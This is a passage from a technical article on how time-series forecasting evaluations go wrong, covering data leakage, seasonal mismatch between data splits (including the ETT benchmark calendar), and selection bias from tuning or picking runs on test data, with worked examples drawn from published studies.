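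| Look-back window | Days ahead | Two-part split | Three-part split | Ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 7 days | 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 days | 1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 days | 2 | −2.5 | 1.6 | 19.3 |
| 10 days | 3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 20.5 |

The small effects for single splits make sense. When the model forecasts one day ahead, the last training target is the day before the first test target, so no test target enters the training data. The first few test windows contain values that were training targets, but a forecaster would already know those values when making the forecast. For forecasts k days ahead, the training data include only k − 1 values from after the day the first test forecast is made.

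Differences of up to 5 percent may have little to do with leakage. The runs started from different random weights, and the clean version covered slightly fewer test days because its first forecast needed a full window of data from the test block.

Ten-fold cross-validation leaks more because the model also trains on data from after the test block. Training windows that start just after the last test window contain some of the test targets. With a 10-day window and forecasts three days ahead, this affects the last 12 of about 145 test targets in each fold. If the model had predicted those 12 perfectly, and its errors were otherwise spread evenly, the RMSE would have fallen by about 4 percent. This overlap is not enough to explain a fall of 20 percent.

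Other details make the 20 percent figure doubtful. For forecasts two days ahead, the clean ten-fold RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs, which is larger than the 0.40 difference between the clean and leaky versions. The leaky version also had a lower error two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), which is implausible. The folds were not shuffled according to the description of the method, but shuffled folds are blamed in the discussion of the results. Shuffling would have put near-duplicates of almost every test window in the training set and could have produced a much larger gap.

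Another comparison in the same paper better isolates the effect of shuffling. After 50 passes through the training data, the LSTM's RMSE in ten-fold cross-validation was 1.67 with randomly assigned windows and 1.85 with windows in time order. Both figures cover the same test data because ten-fold cross-validation tests every window once. Shuffling lowered the apparent error by about 10 percent.

All these percentages come from one model and one smooth series, and a noisier series or a larger network could give different ones. The clean folds also do not simulate real forecasting, because the model still trains on years after the one it is tested on. Blocked cross-validation can remove the overlap by leaving gaps between the folds, but it does not by itself stop a model from training on later data. The 80/20 split avoids training on later data, but its test block has only about 292 days, so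 it misses part of the yearly cycle.

### Leakage in time-ordered data

Keeping data in time order does not help much if the training and test data come from the same short event. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims*, found this problem in a system that detects holes in pipelines from pressure readings. An earlier study had reported 100 percent accuracy using 30-second recordings made at different gas and liquid speeds, with no hole, one hole or two holes in the pipe.

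The earlier study had trained on the first 80 percent of the data and tested on the last 20 percent, with every combination of speeds in both parts. The classifier was therefore trained on the beginning of each recording and tested on the end. When Suleiman and colleagues repeated this kind of split on 15 combinations of speeds, accuracy was 93.3 percent. When they held out one whole combination at a time and removed the speeds from the inputs, accuracy fell to 59.1 percent. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. Changing the split caused 30.7 points of the fall, and removing the speeds caused 3.5.

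Part of the 30.7 points reflects a harder task, because the classifier has to generalise to speeds it has never seen. Whether the first figure is misleading depends on how operators will use the system. If the pipeline always runs at the same speeds, a test at those speeds is reasonable, but it should still use separate recordings.

Forecasters can make a similar mistake when they pool series. For example, a model might train on one meter's record of a July heatwave and be tested on another meter's record of the same heatwave. Splitting all the series at the same date prevents this.

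### Scaling and choosing inputs on the whole series

Rescaling a series with the mean and standard deviation of the whole record lets the test values influence the training data. Suleiman and colleagues computed both statistics from each fold's training data and recommend extracting all features separately within each fold, but they did not measure how much difference this makes.

The effect depends on the model. Linear regression without a penalty gives the same forecasts with any scaling constants, because its coefficients adjust to compensate. Rescaling the inputs also leaves how a tree divides the data essentially unchanged, because the values stay in the same order. For ridge regression and neural networks, the constants change the strength of the penalty or the course of training, but usually only slightly.

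Scaling can matter more when the level of the series changes. Suppose demand peaks at 100 megawatts in the training data and 150 in the test data, and a network's output lies between 0 and 1. If the forecaster maps the training peak to 1, the network can't forecast more than 100 megawatts. Mapping the peak of the whole series to 1 lets the network forecast up to 150, but only because the forecaster already knew how high demand would go.

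Choosing inputs using the whole series is more dangerous because it can make useless inputs appear to improve the forecast. Suppose a forecaster has 90 independent daily values and 200 candidate inputs, none of which has any connection with the target. The strongest of the 200 correlations will typically be about 0.31 in absolute value. If the forecaster picks that input using all 90 days, fits a regression on the first 72 and tests it on the last 18, the squared error on the test days will be about 7 percent lower on average than without the input. This apparent gain disappears if the forecaster picks the input using only the first 72 days.

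This kind of leakage can help a linear model with a single input as much as a network. It is worst on short records, because chance correlations shrink as the number of independent observations grows. Smoothing the whole series before the split can also leak future values, and it makes the test targets easier to predict.

### Baselines that read the future

The seasonal naive forecast can also leak. At horizons beyond one cycle of m steps, its usual formula, ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ₋ₘ, uses values that the forecaster does not have yet. With hourly data and a daily cycle, a forecast 30 hours ahead would copy the true value from 6 hours ahead.

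The correct version keeps repeating the last complete cycle:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₋ₘ₊₁₊₍₍ₕ₋₁₎ ₘₒ𝒹 ₘ₎

where "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. For 30 hours ahead and m = 24, the remainder of 29/24 is 5, so the forecast is the value from 18 hours before the forecast was made. That is the same hour of the day as the target.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?*, measured the effect of this mistake. With a horizon of 336 hours and a daily cycle, only the first 24 forecasts are valid, and the other 312, or 93 percent, copy true values from the test period. On ETTh2, the incorrect version's mean squared error was 15 percent lower than that of trained networks with a look-back window of 12 hours, while the correct version's was 6 percent higher.

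Here the leak makes the simple forecast look more accurate than it is, so it can make a useful network look worthless. Cakiroglu and colleagues discovered the mistake in their own work when they used the validation data to choose the length of the cycle. For every smooth channel, the best length was two time steps, because at that length the faulty formula copied the true value from two steps before the one it was supposed to forecast.

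## What if training and test data come from different seasons?

Splitting a series in time order prevents most leakage, but with a short record, the training, validation and test sets then cover different times of year. Suppose the 90-day electricity record starts on 1 March. With a 60/20/20 split, the forecaster trains on data from 1 March to 23 April, validates on 24 April to 11 May and tests on 12 to 29 May. The training data include cold mornings with electric heating, and the test data probably include none.

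This seasonal mismatch has four separate effects:

| Effect | Reported error | Advantage over a simple baseline | Ranking of deep and shallow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test season is easier than the rest of the year | Too low | Can look larger or smaller | Changes only if some models gain more than others |
| The model never saw the test season | Higher | Usually smaller | Can change, against models trained only on the short record |
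| The validation season differs from the test season | Higher | Usually smaller | Can change, against models that need the most tuning |
| The record cannot separate a trend from a cycle | Low at first, high at long horizons | Can turn negative | Can change, against models that extend a trend |

### Easy seasons

Suppose that persistence, which forecasts by repeating the last value, has an average error of 1.0 in winter and 4.0 in summer, and that a model has errors of 1.1 and 3.2. A forecaster who tests only in winter will report an error of 1.1, about a third of the summer error, even though the model is worse than persistence in winter and better in summer. The model's skill relative to persistence is 1 − 1.1/1.0 = −0.10 in winter and 1 − 3.2/4.0 = 0.20 in summer.

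If each season has the same number of forecasts, the average error is 2.15 for the model and 2.5 for persistence, so the skill over both seasons is 0.14. In this example, testing only in winter overstates the model's accuracy and understates its advantage over persistence, while testing only in summer does the reverse.

If a season multiplied every model's error by the same factor, skill and rankings would stay the same. Here they change because persistence's error is four times as large in summer, while the model's is only about three times as large. Rankings between trained models can reverse in the same way. A linear model with errors of 0.9 in winter and 3.5 in summer would be more accurate than this model in winter but less accurate in summer.

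MASE does not correct for the season, because its denominator comes from the training data. For one-step-ahead forecasts, the denominator is the persistence error in the training season. If the forecaster trains in summer and tests in winter, the model has a seemingly excellent MASE of 1.1/4.0, or about 0.28, but does worse than persistence, which has a MASE of 0.25 on the same winter data. If the forecaster trains in winter and tests in summer, the model's MASE is 3.2, even though it beats persistence by 20 percent.

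Real seasons can differ by this much. Assouline, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *SwAIther-Precip*, used neural networks to turn the coarse forecasts of a global AI weather model into rainfall forecasts on a one-kilometre grid over Switzerland. They measured accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole predicted distribution with the outcome and equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single number. Lower is better. One version of their system, trained on 2019 to 2022, had these errors:

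| Test period | CRPS | Mean squared error where it rained |
|---|---|---|
| Full year (2023) | 0.507 | 12.97 |
| November and December | 0.352 | 3.80 |
| Winter | 0.305 | 2.38 |
| Spring | 0.422 | 7.92 |
| Summer | 0.754 | 31.52 |
| Autumn | 0.493 | 6.46 |

Testing the same model on only November and December lowers the CRPS by 31 percent. The squared error is 13 times as large in summer as in winter, mainly because summer storms are intense and their locations are hard to predict. These seasonal results do not include a baseline, so they are evidence that testing in an easier season inflates a model's absolute accuracy, but not that it inflates the model's advantage over a baseline. In the London household study, the Transformer's advantage over the baseline stayed fairly stable from quarter to quarter.

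An easy test period can hide that a model is being used outside its training conditions. Assouline and colleagues trained another version on only two of the day's four six-hour periods. Its CRPS was 0.434 on those periods and 0.374 on the two it had never seen. The unseen periods were easier on average because one was the second half of the night. The other was the afternoon, when the CRPS was 0.500. The global model's uncorrected forecasts also had about twice the squared error in the afternoon as at night, so the difference came from the weather, not the training.

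Arpogaus, Voss and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Term Density Forecasting of Low-Voltage Load using Bernstein-Polynomial Normalizing Flows*, trained networks on the half-hourly electricity use of Irish households from 14 July 2009 to 31 July 2010. They tested them on new households in the same period, on the training households from August to December 2010, and on new households in those later months. Every model was more accurate for new households in the training period than for the training households in the later months.

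The researchers conclude that seasonal fluctuations mattered more than individual habits. However, the training data cover more than a year, including one August to December. The later months of 2010 may simply have been harder to forecast. Leakage is another possible cause, because the new households had the same weather and holidays as the training households. The raw errors are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Whichever is right, a test on new meters from the same weeks as the training data would have made the networks look more accurate than they were in the following months.

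### Seasons the model has never seen

A baseline that copies recent values follows the season automatically, but a trained model does so only if its inputs and parameters can represent conditions outside the training data. *SolNet* (Depoortere, Driesen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying the month in which the training data ended.

They forecast the next day's hourly output of 40 rooftop solar systems in the Netherlands. Their LSTM had three layers of 400 units, or roughly 3.2 million parameters. It read the previous 24 hourly values and the time of day, so no input told it the date. The baseline copied the previous day. In every case the researchers kept a full year of data for testing, so an easy test season could not explain the results. The table shows how far the LSTM's RMSE was above (+) or below (−) the baseline's, in percent:

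| Months of training data | Ending in May | June | July | September | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7 | +25 | +18 | +16 | +34 | +37 |
| 3 | −16 | +8 | −3 | −3 | +8 | +26 |
| 4 | −16 | −17 | +15 | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| 5 | n/a | −20 | −16 | +13 | −3 | +4 |
| 7 | n/a | n/a | n/a | −14 | −17 | −14 |

With three months of data, the LSTM was 16 percent better than the baseline when trained on March to May and 26 percent worse when trained on October to December. Two forecasters who each tried one of these periods would reach opposite conclusions about whether three months is enough. With seven or more months of data, the LSTM beat the baseline whichever month the record ended in.

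The LSTM's main error was to underestimate the peaks, as one would expect when a network is trained only on winter data and then tested on summer data. Depoortere and colleagues argue that the training data needs to include the sunniest days, which were usually in April or May.

Their results only partly fit this explanation. April to July includes those days, but the LSTM trained on these months was 15 percent worse than the baseline. Adding March made it 16 percent better. Training on August to November also beat the baseline, without any spring data. A mixture of bright and dull months may matter more than the brightest day, although July to December is also a mixture and left the LSTM 6 percent worse. Some of these differences may come from chance in training or the choice of validation days.

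The same pattern appears in the southern hemisphere. For 299 homes in Australia, Depoortere and colleagues used training data that ended in July, which is midwinter there. The LSTM needed more than seven months of data, reaching back to the previous summer, to beat the baseline consistently.

Scaling adds to the problem. If a forecaster rescales a winter month to values between 0 and 1, the same scaling can give summer values of 2 or 3. Depoortere and colleagues avoided this by scaling with each system's maximum output, calculated from its specifications as rated peak power less 14 percent for losses. This number is available before the system has produced any data, so using it is not leakage.

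Two changes made the LSTM much less dependent on the season. With weather forecasts as additional inputs, it needed two months of data to beat the baseline on average, instead of seven. Sunlight and humidity provide much of the information about the time of year that the network would otherwise have to learn. The other change was pretraining on simulated output for the same locations from 2005 to 2019, which let the LSTM beat the baseline even with no local data. An unseen season is therefore a problem for a network trained from scratch on a short record, but not for deep models in general. The study did not test a fitted shallow model, so it does not show whether a linear regression would have done better than the LSTM.

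Forecasters can try to reduce the mismatch by choosing training data from a similar season. Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) tried this for electricity demand in Switzerland and the United Kingdom in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*. Their data ran from November 2023 to February 2025, and they made day-ahead forecasts for the last twelve months. They trained boosted trees on fixed 90-day blocks, using winter 2023/24 to forecast spring, autumn and the following winter, and using spring to forecast summer. Only the second winter had a training block from the same season, because the data included no earlier spring, summer or full autumn.

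The simplest baseline averaged demand at the same time of day over the previous seven days. The table shows mean absolute errors, after dividing each series by a near-maximum of its preceding two weeks:

| Level | Seven-day average | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Chronos-2, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss postcode areas | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.042 |
| UK substations | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.074 |
| UK low-voltage feeders | 0.091 | 0.115 | 0.094 |

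Even with seasonal matching, the trees' errors were 26 to 45 percent higher than those of the seven-day average. One likely reason is that the seven-day average and Chronos-2 always used recent demand, while the trees for the second winter had learned from data about a year old. The trees' listed inputs were the weather, the calendar and holidays, without past demand. The study did not train trees on the latest 90 days, so it does not show whether matching the season helped or hurt.

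The trees did better during hours of high demand. On the low-voltage feeders, their error in those hours was 0.173, compared with 0.199 for the seven-day average and 0.138 for Chronos-2. The weather inputs may have helped them predict peaks that an average smooths out.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also provide some evidence that one model's advantage over another can depend on the season. In hours of high demand, Chronos-2's percentage error differed by only 0.68 points between its best and worst season in the Swiss areas, and by 1.86 points at the substations. For the averages and the trees, the difference was about 2 to 3.5 points. A test in a single season could therefore have made Chronos-2's lead look larger or smaller than it was over the full year.

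The Weather data set, a standard benchmark, covers only about a year, and its last 20 percent is the test set. The test period is therefore about 73 days from a part of the year that the training data do not contain. Many models still forecast it well, which suggests that an unseen season does little harm to forecasts that can rely on the latest values.

### The calendar of the ETT benchmark

The split of the ETT data goes back to *Informer* (2020), which used 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. *Sonnet* (2025) gives the start date of the hourly data, 1 July 2016, and the size of each part in hours. In practice, a "month" is 30 days. The data file in the *Time Series Library*, a public collection of forecasting data sets, begins on the same date and ends at 19:00 on 26 June 2018. This gives the following calendar:

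| Part | Hours | Dates | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,640 | 1 July 2016 – 25 June 2017 | All four, once each |
| Validation | 2,880 | 26 June – 23 October 2017 | Summer and early autumn |
| Test | 2,880 | 24 October 2017 – 20 February 2018 | Late autumn and winter |
| Unused | 3,020 | 21 February – 26 June 2018 | Mostly spring |

The models train on every season once, so the test season is not new to them. But researchers choose settings and stopping points using data from summer and early autumn, then test on late autumn and winter. Published errors from this split therefore don't measure how well the models forecast spring or summer. All four ETT data sets cover the same two years, so a model that performs best on all of them may just be good at forecasting one particular winter in China.

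A different split can change the season of the test data as well as the amount of training data. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) used 16 months of ETTm2 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. With 30-day months, its validation period is the usual test period, and its test period runs from late February to June. The paper attributes changes in performance to the difference in splits. The longer training set and the new test season could both contribute, so its forecast errors are not comparable with those from the standard split.

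### Tuning on the wrong season

A validation set from the wrong season can lead a forecaster to keep the wrong version of a model. For example, when Depoortere and colleagues trained a network on data from October to December, they used the last 18 days of December as the validation set to choose the best version during training. On those short, dark days, a network that never predicts high output can still have a low error.

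*Ellipsoidal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports how this can change a ranking on ETTh1. The paper trained the Transformer PatchTST, the feedforward network TimeMixer, the linear model DLinear and its own model, Fern. The table shows their mean squared errors on the test data after one and after six epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Model | After 1 epoch | After 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
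| PatchTST | 6.85 | 6.21 |
| TimeMixer | 7.38 | 7.34 |
| DLinear | 7.79 | 7.39 |
| Fern | 18.88 | 5.51 |

All three deep models had their lowest test error after six epochs, but by then their validation errors were around 45 percent higher than after the first. Ordinary early stopping would therefore keep the versions from the first epoch. Fern is by far the worst of the four models when those versions are used, but the best when every model trains for six epochs.

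This is the clearest evidence here that a mismatch between validation and test data can affect the comparison of deep and shallow models, but it is limited. Only Fern's position relative to DLinear changed, since PatchTST and TimeMixer beat DLinear at both stopping points. A forecaster also could not have known to train for six epochs without looking at the test data. The result shows that early stopping can put a deep model at a disadvantage, but it is not a fair estimate of how good Fern is.

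Shallow models can suffer from the same problem. When Ait Yahia and colleagues used validation data to choose from a wider range of ridge penalties for the Exchange data set, they selected stronger penalties, and the full linear map's test error at 720 days rose from 0.916 to 1.10. Exchange rates have no stable yearly cycle, so this was a shift between periods rather than seasons, but the mechanism is the same. A model with no settings to choose, such as the seasonal naive forecast with a known cycle, avoids the problem. Networks are usually the most exposed, because forecasters must choose when to stop training them as well as several settings.

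Longer records reduce the problem only if the validation set becomes long enough. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) splits two- and three-year records of buildings' electricity use into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. For the buildings at Arizona State University, whose data cover 2017 to 2019, validation runs from early February to late May 2019 and testing from late May to December. The models trained on two summers, but the researchers chose the models' settings using months before the main cooling season and tested them on a period that included it. A 10 percent validation set would need a ten-year record to cover a full year.

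### Trend or cycle?

In a record that covers less than a year, each date appears at most once, so the day of the year and the time since the record began carry the same information. If electricity demand falls from March to May, no model can learn from that series alone whether customers are using less each year or heating less in spring. It needs data from the same season in at least one other year, or information from another source.

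Assuming a shape for the cycle helps little. Suppose a temperature follows a yearly sine wave that swings 10 degrees above and below its average, with no long-term trend. A forecaster fits a straight line to data from the three months in which the temperature rises fastest. Within those months, the line is never more than about 0.3 degrees from the wave, so validation data from the same period would not reveal the mistake.

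Three months after the record ends, the line forecasts 22 degrees above average, while the true value is 7 above. After six months, the forecast is 37 above and the true value is 7 below. Persistence would have forecast 7 above throughout, which happens to match the true value at three months but is 14 degrees too high at six.

The forecaster could instead fit a line and a yearly sine wave together. If r is the correlation between them over the record, fitting both multiplies the variance of the estimated slope by 1/(1 − r²), compared with fitting the line alone. In this example, even if the timing of the wave is known, the factor is about 1,300 for a three-month record, 2.5 for a full year centred on the same point, and 1.2 for two years. With only three months of data, the forecaster therefore needs extremely precise measurements to tell the line from the wave. Taking more measurements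 per day would help only if their errors were independent.

This effect can put shallow models at a disadvantage. Holt's method and ARIMA with a constant drift extend a trend indefinitely, while boosted trees level off. A network that subtracts the mean of its look-back window may also stay closer to the recent level, depending on what it learned. But the choice of trend matters more than depth, since a shallow model can also have a damped trend or no trend. For forecasts one day ahead, the choice hardly matters, because the straight line in the example is off by only about 0.35 degrees on the first day after the record ends.

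In the ETT benchmark, the gap between validation and test errors could also come from trend drift, seasonal change or both. *Ellipsoidal Time Series Forecasting* suggests that it is probably due to slow trend drift. However, the end of the training data and most of the validation data come from summer, while the test data come from late autumn and winter. One year of training data and eight further months are not enough to separate the two causes, although the unused data from spring 2018 would add a second spring for comparison.

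### Interleaving the seasons

Some researchers avoid seasonal mismatch by alternating training and test periods throughout the record. Both sets then contain every season in similar proportions, and an easy or difficult month affects both. The disadvantage is that every test period has training data just before and after it.

In *kPF-AE-LSTM*, Sen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) used this method for buildings with solar panels, where a conventional split might train a model mostly on summer data. They cut the series into windows and used every fourth window for testing and the rest for training. In their illustration, the windows are three steps long and start one step apart. The test window covering steps 4 to 6 therefore shares two of its three values with each of the neighboring training windows, which cover steps 3 to 5 and 5 to 7.

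The overlap would be much larger with the real windows. For day-ahead forecasts, the model read 480 past values at 15-minute intervals and predicted the next 96. If these windows also started one step apart, each test window shared 575 of its 576 values with a neighbouring training window, which is almost the same leakage as in a random shuffle.

The results therefore warrant caution. Sen and colleagues report an average percentage error under 6 percent for day-ahead forecasts of a single building without solar panels, with no significant difference between summer and winter. In the grid study, the lowest percentage error on low-voltage feeders was about 21 percent, even though a feeder should be easier to forecast than one building because it combines the demand of many customers. The data sets differ, so this comparison does not prove that leakage caused the low error, but balancing the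 seasons in the training and test data cannot correct for near-duplicate windows.

Assouline and colleagues interleaved their data more carefully. They trained on the first six days of each week and tested on the seventh, with at least six hours between the rainfall periods in the two sets. They also checked whether the training days next to each test day had made the results look too good. On data from 2023, the model trained with the weekly split had a CRPS of 0.533, compared with 0.507 for the model trained only on 2019 to 2022. If nearby training days had given the weekly model a large advantage, it should have had the lower error, but its error was 5 percent higher.

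The weekly split produced a lower overall error, 0.434, when the test days came from all five years. The same model had an error of 0.533 for 2023, so that year seems to have been harder to forecast than average. This is another difference in absolute accuracy, and the comparison shows no sign that leakage inflated the model's skill.

A six-hour gap may be enough for rainfall because it changes quickly. At a typical point in Switzerland, the correlation between rainfall amounts fell below 0.2 within 12 hours. For rainfall averaged over the whole area, this took about 36 hours. Temperature and electricity demand can stay unusually high or low for much longer, so a six-hour gap would protect them less.

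The input window also limits how short the training blocks can be. The Swiss model corrected one weather forecast at a time and did not read a long history of rainfall. With one week of input and one day of output, each example from the 90-day electricity record spans eight days and would not fit in a six-day training block. The forecaster would need longer blocks, and a 90-day record has room for only a few.

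## How does picking the best result create false wins?

A forecaster can split the data in time order, match the seasons and still report a false win after trying many models and keeping the one with the lowest error. Every measured error depends partly on luck, and the lowest of many is usually low partly because of good luck, so it tends to underestimate the model's true error. Statisticians call this selection bias.

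### How far the lowest error falls

Let k models have the same true error μ, and let each measured error be μ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The expected value of the lowest measured error is

μ − cₖs

where cₖ is the expected maximum of k standard normal values. The first five values below come from a table published by the University of Washington, and the last two are approximations.

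| Models tried (k) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cₖ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

With 30 equally good models, the lowest measured error is about two standard deviations too low on average. This bias is proportional to the noise but grows slowly with the number of models tried, so the first few add most of it.

Shorter validation sets give noisier error estimates. In the 90-day electricity record, the validation set has 18 days. If the mean absolute error averages 10 megawatts and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4, the mean over 18 independent days has a standard error of 4/√18, or 0.94. The best of 30 equally good models would then appear to have an error of 8.1 megawatts, 19 percent too low. If errors on nearby days are similar, so that the 18 days are only as informative as six independent days, the best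 model's apparent error falls to 6.7 megawatts.

These figures assume that each model has its own luck, but all the models forecast the same days. A difficult week raises all their errors together and doesn't affect which one wins. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the bias is

cₖs√(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the bias in the 18-day example is 0.6 megawatts instead of 1.9. Trying many nearly identical models therefore produces less bias than trying the same number of very different ones.

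Real models also differ in quality, so picking the best does some good. If their true errors vary with variance τ² and the noise that is specific to each model has variance v, the real share of the winner's apparent lead over the average model is

τ² / (τ² + v)

With ρ = 0.9, the model-specific noise in the 18-day example has a standard deviation of 0.30 megawatts. If the models' true errors also have a standard deviation of 0.30 megawatts, half of the winner's lead is real. With 180 days of validation data, 91 percent of the lead would be real.

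Deep models usually benefit more from this bias because forecasters have more versions of them to choose from. A ridge regression has only a penalty to tune, and similar penalties give similar forecasts. For a network, trying every combination of five widths, four learning rates and ten seeds gives 200 results, and the forecasts often differ more from one another.

### Overfitting the validation set

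In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that tuning can overfit in the same way as training. They simulated 1,000 samples of 64 rows each and trained a classifier on every sample, using ridge regression on nonlinear features with three settings. They then adjusted the settings step by step to lower the cross-validation error. That error fell throughout, but the average error on new data fell only at first and began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps.

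They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. The simple version had two settings. The flexible version had one setting for each input plus a penalty, and it could reproduce the simple version exactly by making all the input settings equal. These are some of the results:

| Data set | Training rows | Inputs | Selection error, simple | Selection error, flexible | Test error, simple (%) | Test error, flexible (%) |
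|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7 | 22.8 |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 9 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 26.7 | 28.8 |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The selection error is the sum of squared errors in leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one row at a time. The flexible version had a lower selection error on 11 of the 13 data sets but a higher test error on 10. The three exceptions included the two largest data sets. Cawley and Talbot conclude that the problem is worst with little data and many settings to tune.

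Tuning even two settings can noticeably bias the error estimate. When Cawley and Talbot tuned the simple version on all the data before cross-validating, the estimated error was lower on every data set than when they repeated the tuning inside each fold. The difference reached 1.2 percentage points on the breast cancer data, more than the typical gap between competing classifiers.

The bias also does not cancel out when researchers compare models. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut, which tunes a model on the first five splits of the data and uses the median settings for all the splits. On the heart data, the shortcut lowered the ridge classifier's error by 1.0 point and the Gaussian process classifier's by only 0.3. Three classifiers performed similarly in a fair test, but when one of them used the shortcut, it looked significantly better than the other two. These experiments concern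 classification with independent rows, so the effect sizes do not carry over to forecasting. Dependent rows should make the problem worse, since they reduce the effective size of the validation set.

### Trading strategies without skill

Investors face the same problem when they choose a trading strategy by backtesting, or simulating how it would have performed on past prices. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how good the best of k worthless strategies will look. They measured performance by the annualized Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

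If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, its estimate from one year of data is approximately standard normal. The highest of ten such estimates has an expected value of 1.57 by their approximation, close to the 1.54 in the table above. With y years of data, the expected maximum of k estimates is cₖ/√y. With five years of data, a researcher can try at most 45 independent strategies before the highest estimate has an expected value of 1, even if every strategy's true ratio is zero.

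This calculation assumes the strategies are independent. Bailey and colleagues point out that related strategies count as fewer attempts, so the limit of 45 is conservative. But an investor can't apply any such limit without knowing how many strategies the analyst tried, and analysts rarely report that number.

### An audit of stock index forecasts

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, tested whether networks can forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They trained on about 3,840 trading days from 2006 to 2021 and tested on the next 966. The inputs included the latest close, interest rates, unemployment and measures of recent price movements. They trained each network with 30 seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of its RMSE, in index points:

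| Model | Test RMSE |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 |
| Best of five linear models (LASSO) | 54.63 |
| Best LSTM (one layer, 30 units) | 54.06 ± 0.56 |
| Best network overall (three-layer recurrent network) | 53.97 ± 0.31 |

The best LSTM had a lower error than every linear model, but neither type beat persistence. Without persistence in the comparison, this result would have looked like a success for deep learning.

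Reporting only the best seed would have changed the result again, making the LSTM appear to beat persistence even though its mean RMSE is worse. The lowest of 30 normally distributed values is expected to fall about 2.04 standard deviations below the mean, so the best LSTM run should be 2.04 × 0.56, or about 1.1 points, below the LSTM's mean. That gives an RMSE of about 52.9, which is lower than that of persistence.

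The runs fit this calculation reasonably well. In a separate set of ten seeds for the three-layer network, the standard deviation was 0.37, so the predicted best run was 0.57 below the mean, and the actual best run was 0.73 below it. Among 180 runs of single-layer recurrent networks without the LSTM's gates, the lowest RMSE was 52.99, although all six versions had a mean RMSE above 56.

The LSTM beat the linear models partly because of how its size was selected. Sitaula and Opitz tuned the optimiser, learning rate and batch size on validation data, but chose the network size with the lowest mean error on the test set. The six single-layer LSTMs had an average error of 55.35, worse than all five linear models, and only four of the 24 network versions beat LASSO. The finding that persistence beat the networks still holds, because the selection favoured the networks.

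The audit identifies three practices that make published results look too good:

- Some researchers smooth the test prices as well as the training prices, so they measure the distance to a smoothed curve. Sitaula and Opitz put the effect at 10 to 20 points.
- Some leave out the persistence forecast. This does not change a model's error, but it hides how little the error means.
- Some report only the best of many runs, which Sitaula and Opitz expect to lower the error by 1 to 3 points.

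They estimate that together these practices could turn a properly measured error of about 55 into a reported 34. They report no run with smoothed test prices, and the 21-point drop is near the top of the range that their separate estimates allow.

A simple calculation suggests that the estimate is plausible. If prices follow a random walk, the persistence forecast's error is the size of a typical daily step, here 53 points. If each price is then averaged with the prices of the day before and the day after, the change from one smoothed value to the next is a third of the sum of three daily steps, so its typical size is 53/√3, or about 31 points. Persistence on the smoothed series would therefore have an error below 34 without any forecasting ability. Each smoothed value also contains the next day's price, which a forecaster would not have.

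The audit indicates how much harder it would be to compare the models on a short record, although it does not show that the networks lost for lack of data, since it used two decades of daily data. Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten LSTMs and compared them with persistence using a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference in squared error could be due to chance. The LSTMs' RMSE was 0.74 points higher, which was not statistically significant even with 966 test days. The test statistic implies that the standard error of this difference was about 0.55 points. With 60 equally volatile test days, it would be about 2.2 points, or about three times the difference between the models.

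### Using the test set more than once

A test set gradually loses its purpose if researchers use it to choose inputs, window lengths or network designs. Checking the training code for leakage would not reveal this, because no test values enter the training data.

Choosing settings on the test set lowers some models' errors more than others'. Sun and colleagues chose each model's look-back window once on the test set and once on the validation set. For 720-hour forecasts on ETTh1, using the test set instead of the validation set lowered iTransformer's error from 0.733 to 0.516 and DUET's from 0.523 to 0.450, but left the error of their own simple network at 0.436. Part of this may come from seasonal differences between ETTh1's validation and test periods rather than from luck. Either way, a forecaster could not have obtained the lower errors in practice.

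Picking the best seed could also have changed that ranking. Across ten runs with the window chosen on the test set, DUET's error had a standard deviation of 0.016. The best of ten runs should be about 0.025 below the mean, at roughly 0.426, which would have put DUET ahead of the simple network. Sun and colleagues note that earlier papers typically reported a single result.

*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) shows how much the reported error can depend on how candidate forecasts are used. It generated four candidates for ETTh1 with a small Chronos model. Picking the one with the lowest validation error gave a test error 4.0 percent higher than the unmodified model's. Using the test values to pick gave an error 8.2 percent lower than the unmodified model's, and averaging all four candidates, which requires no choice, gave one 3.7 percent lower.

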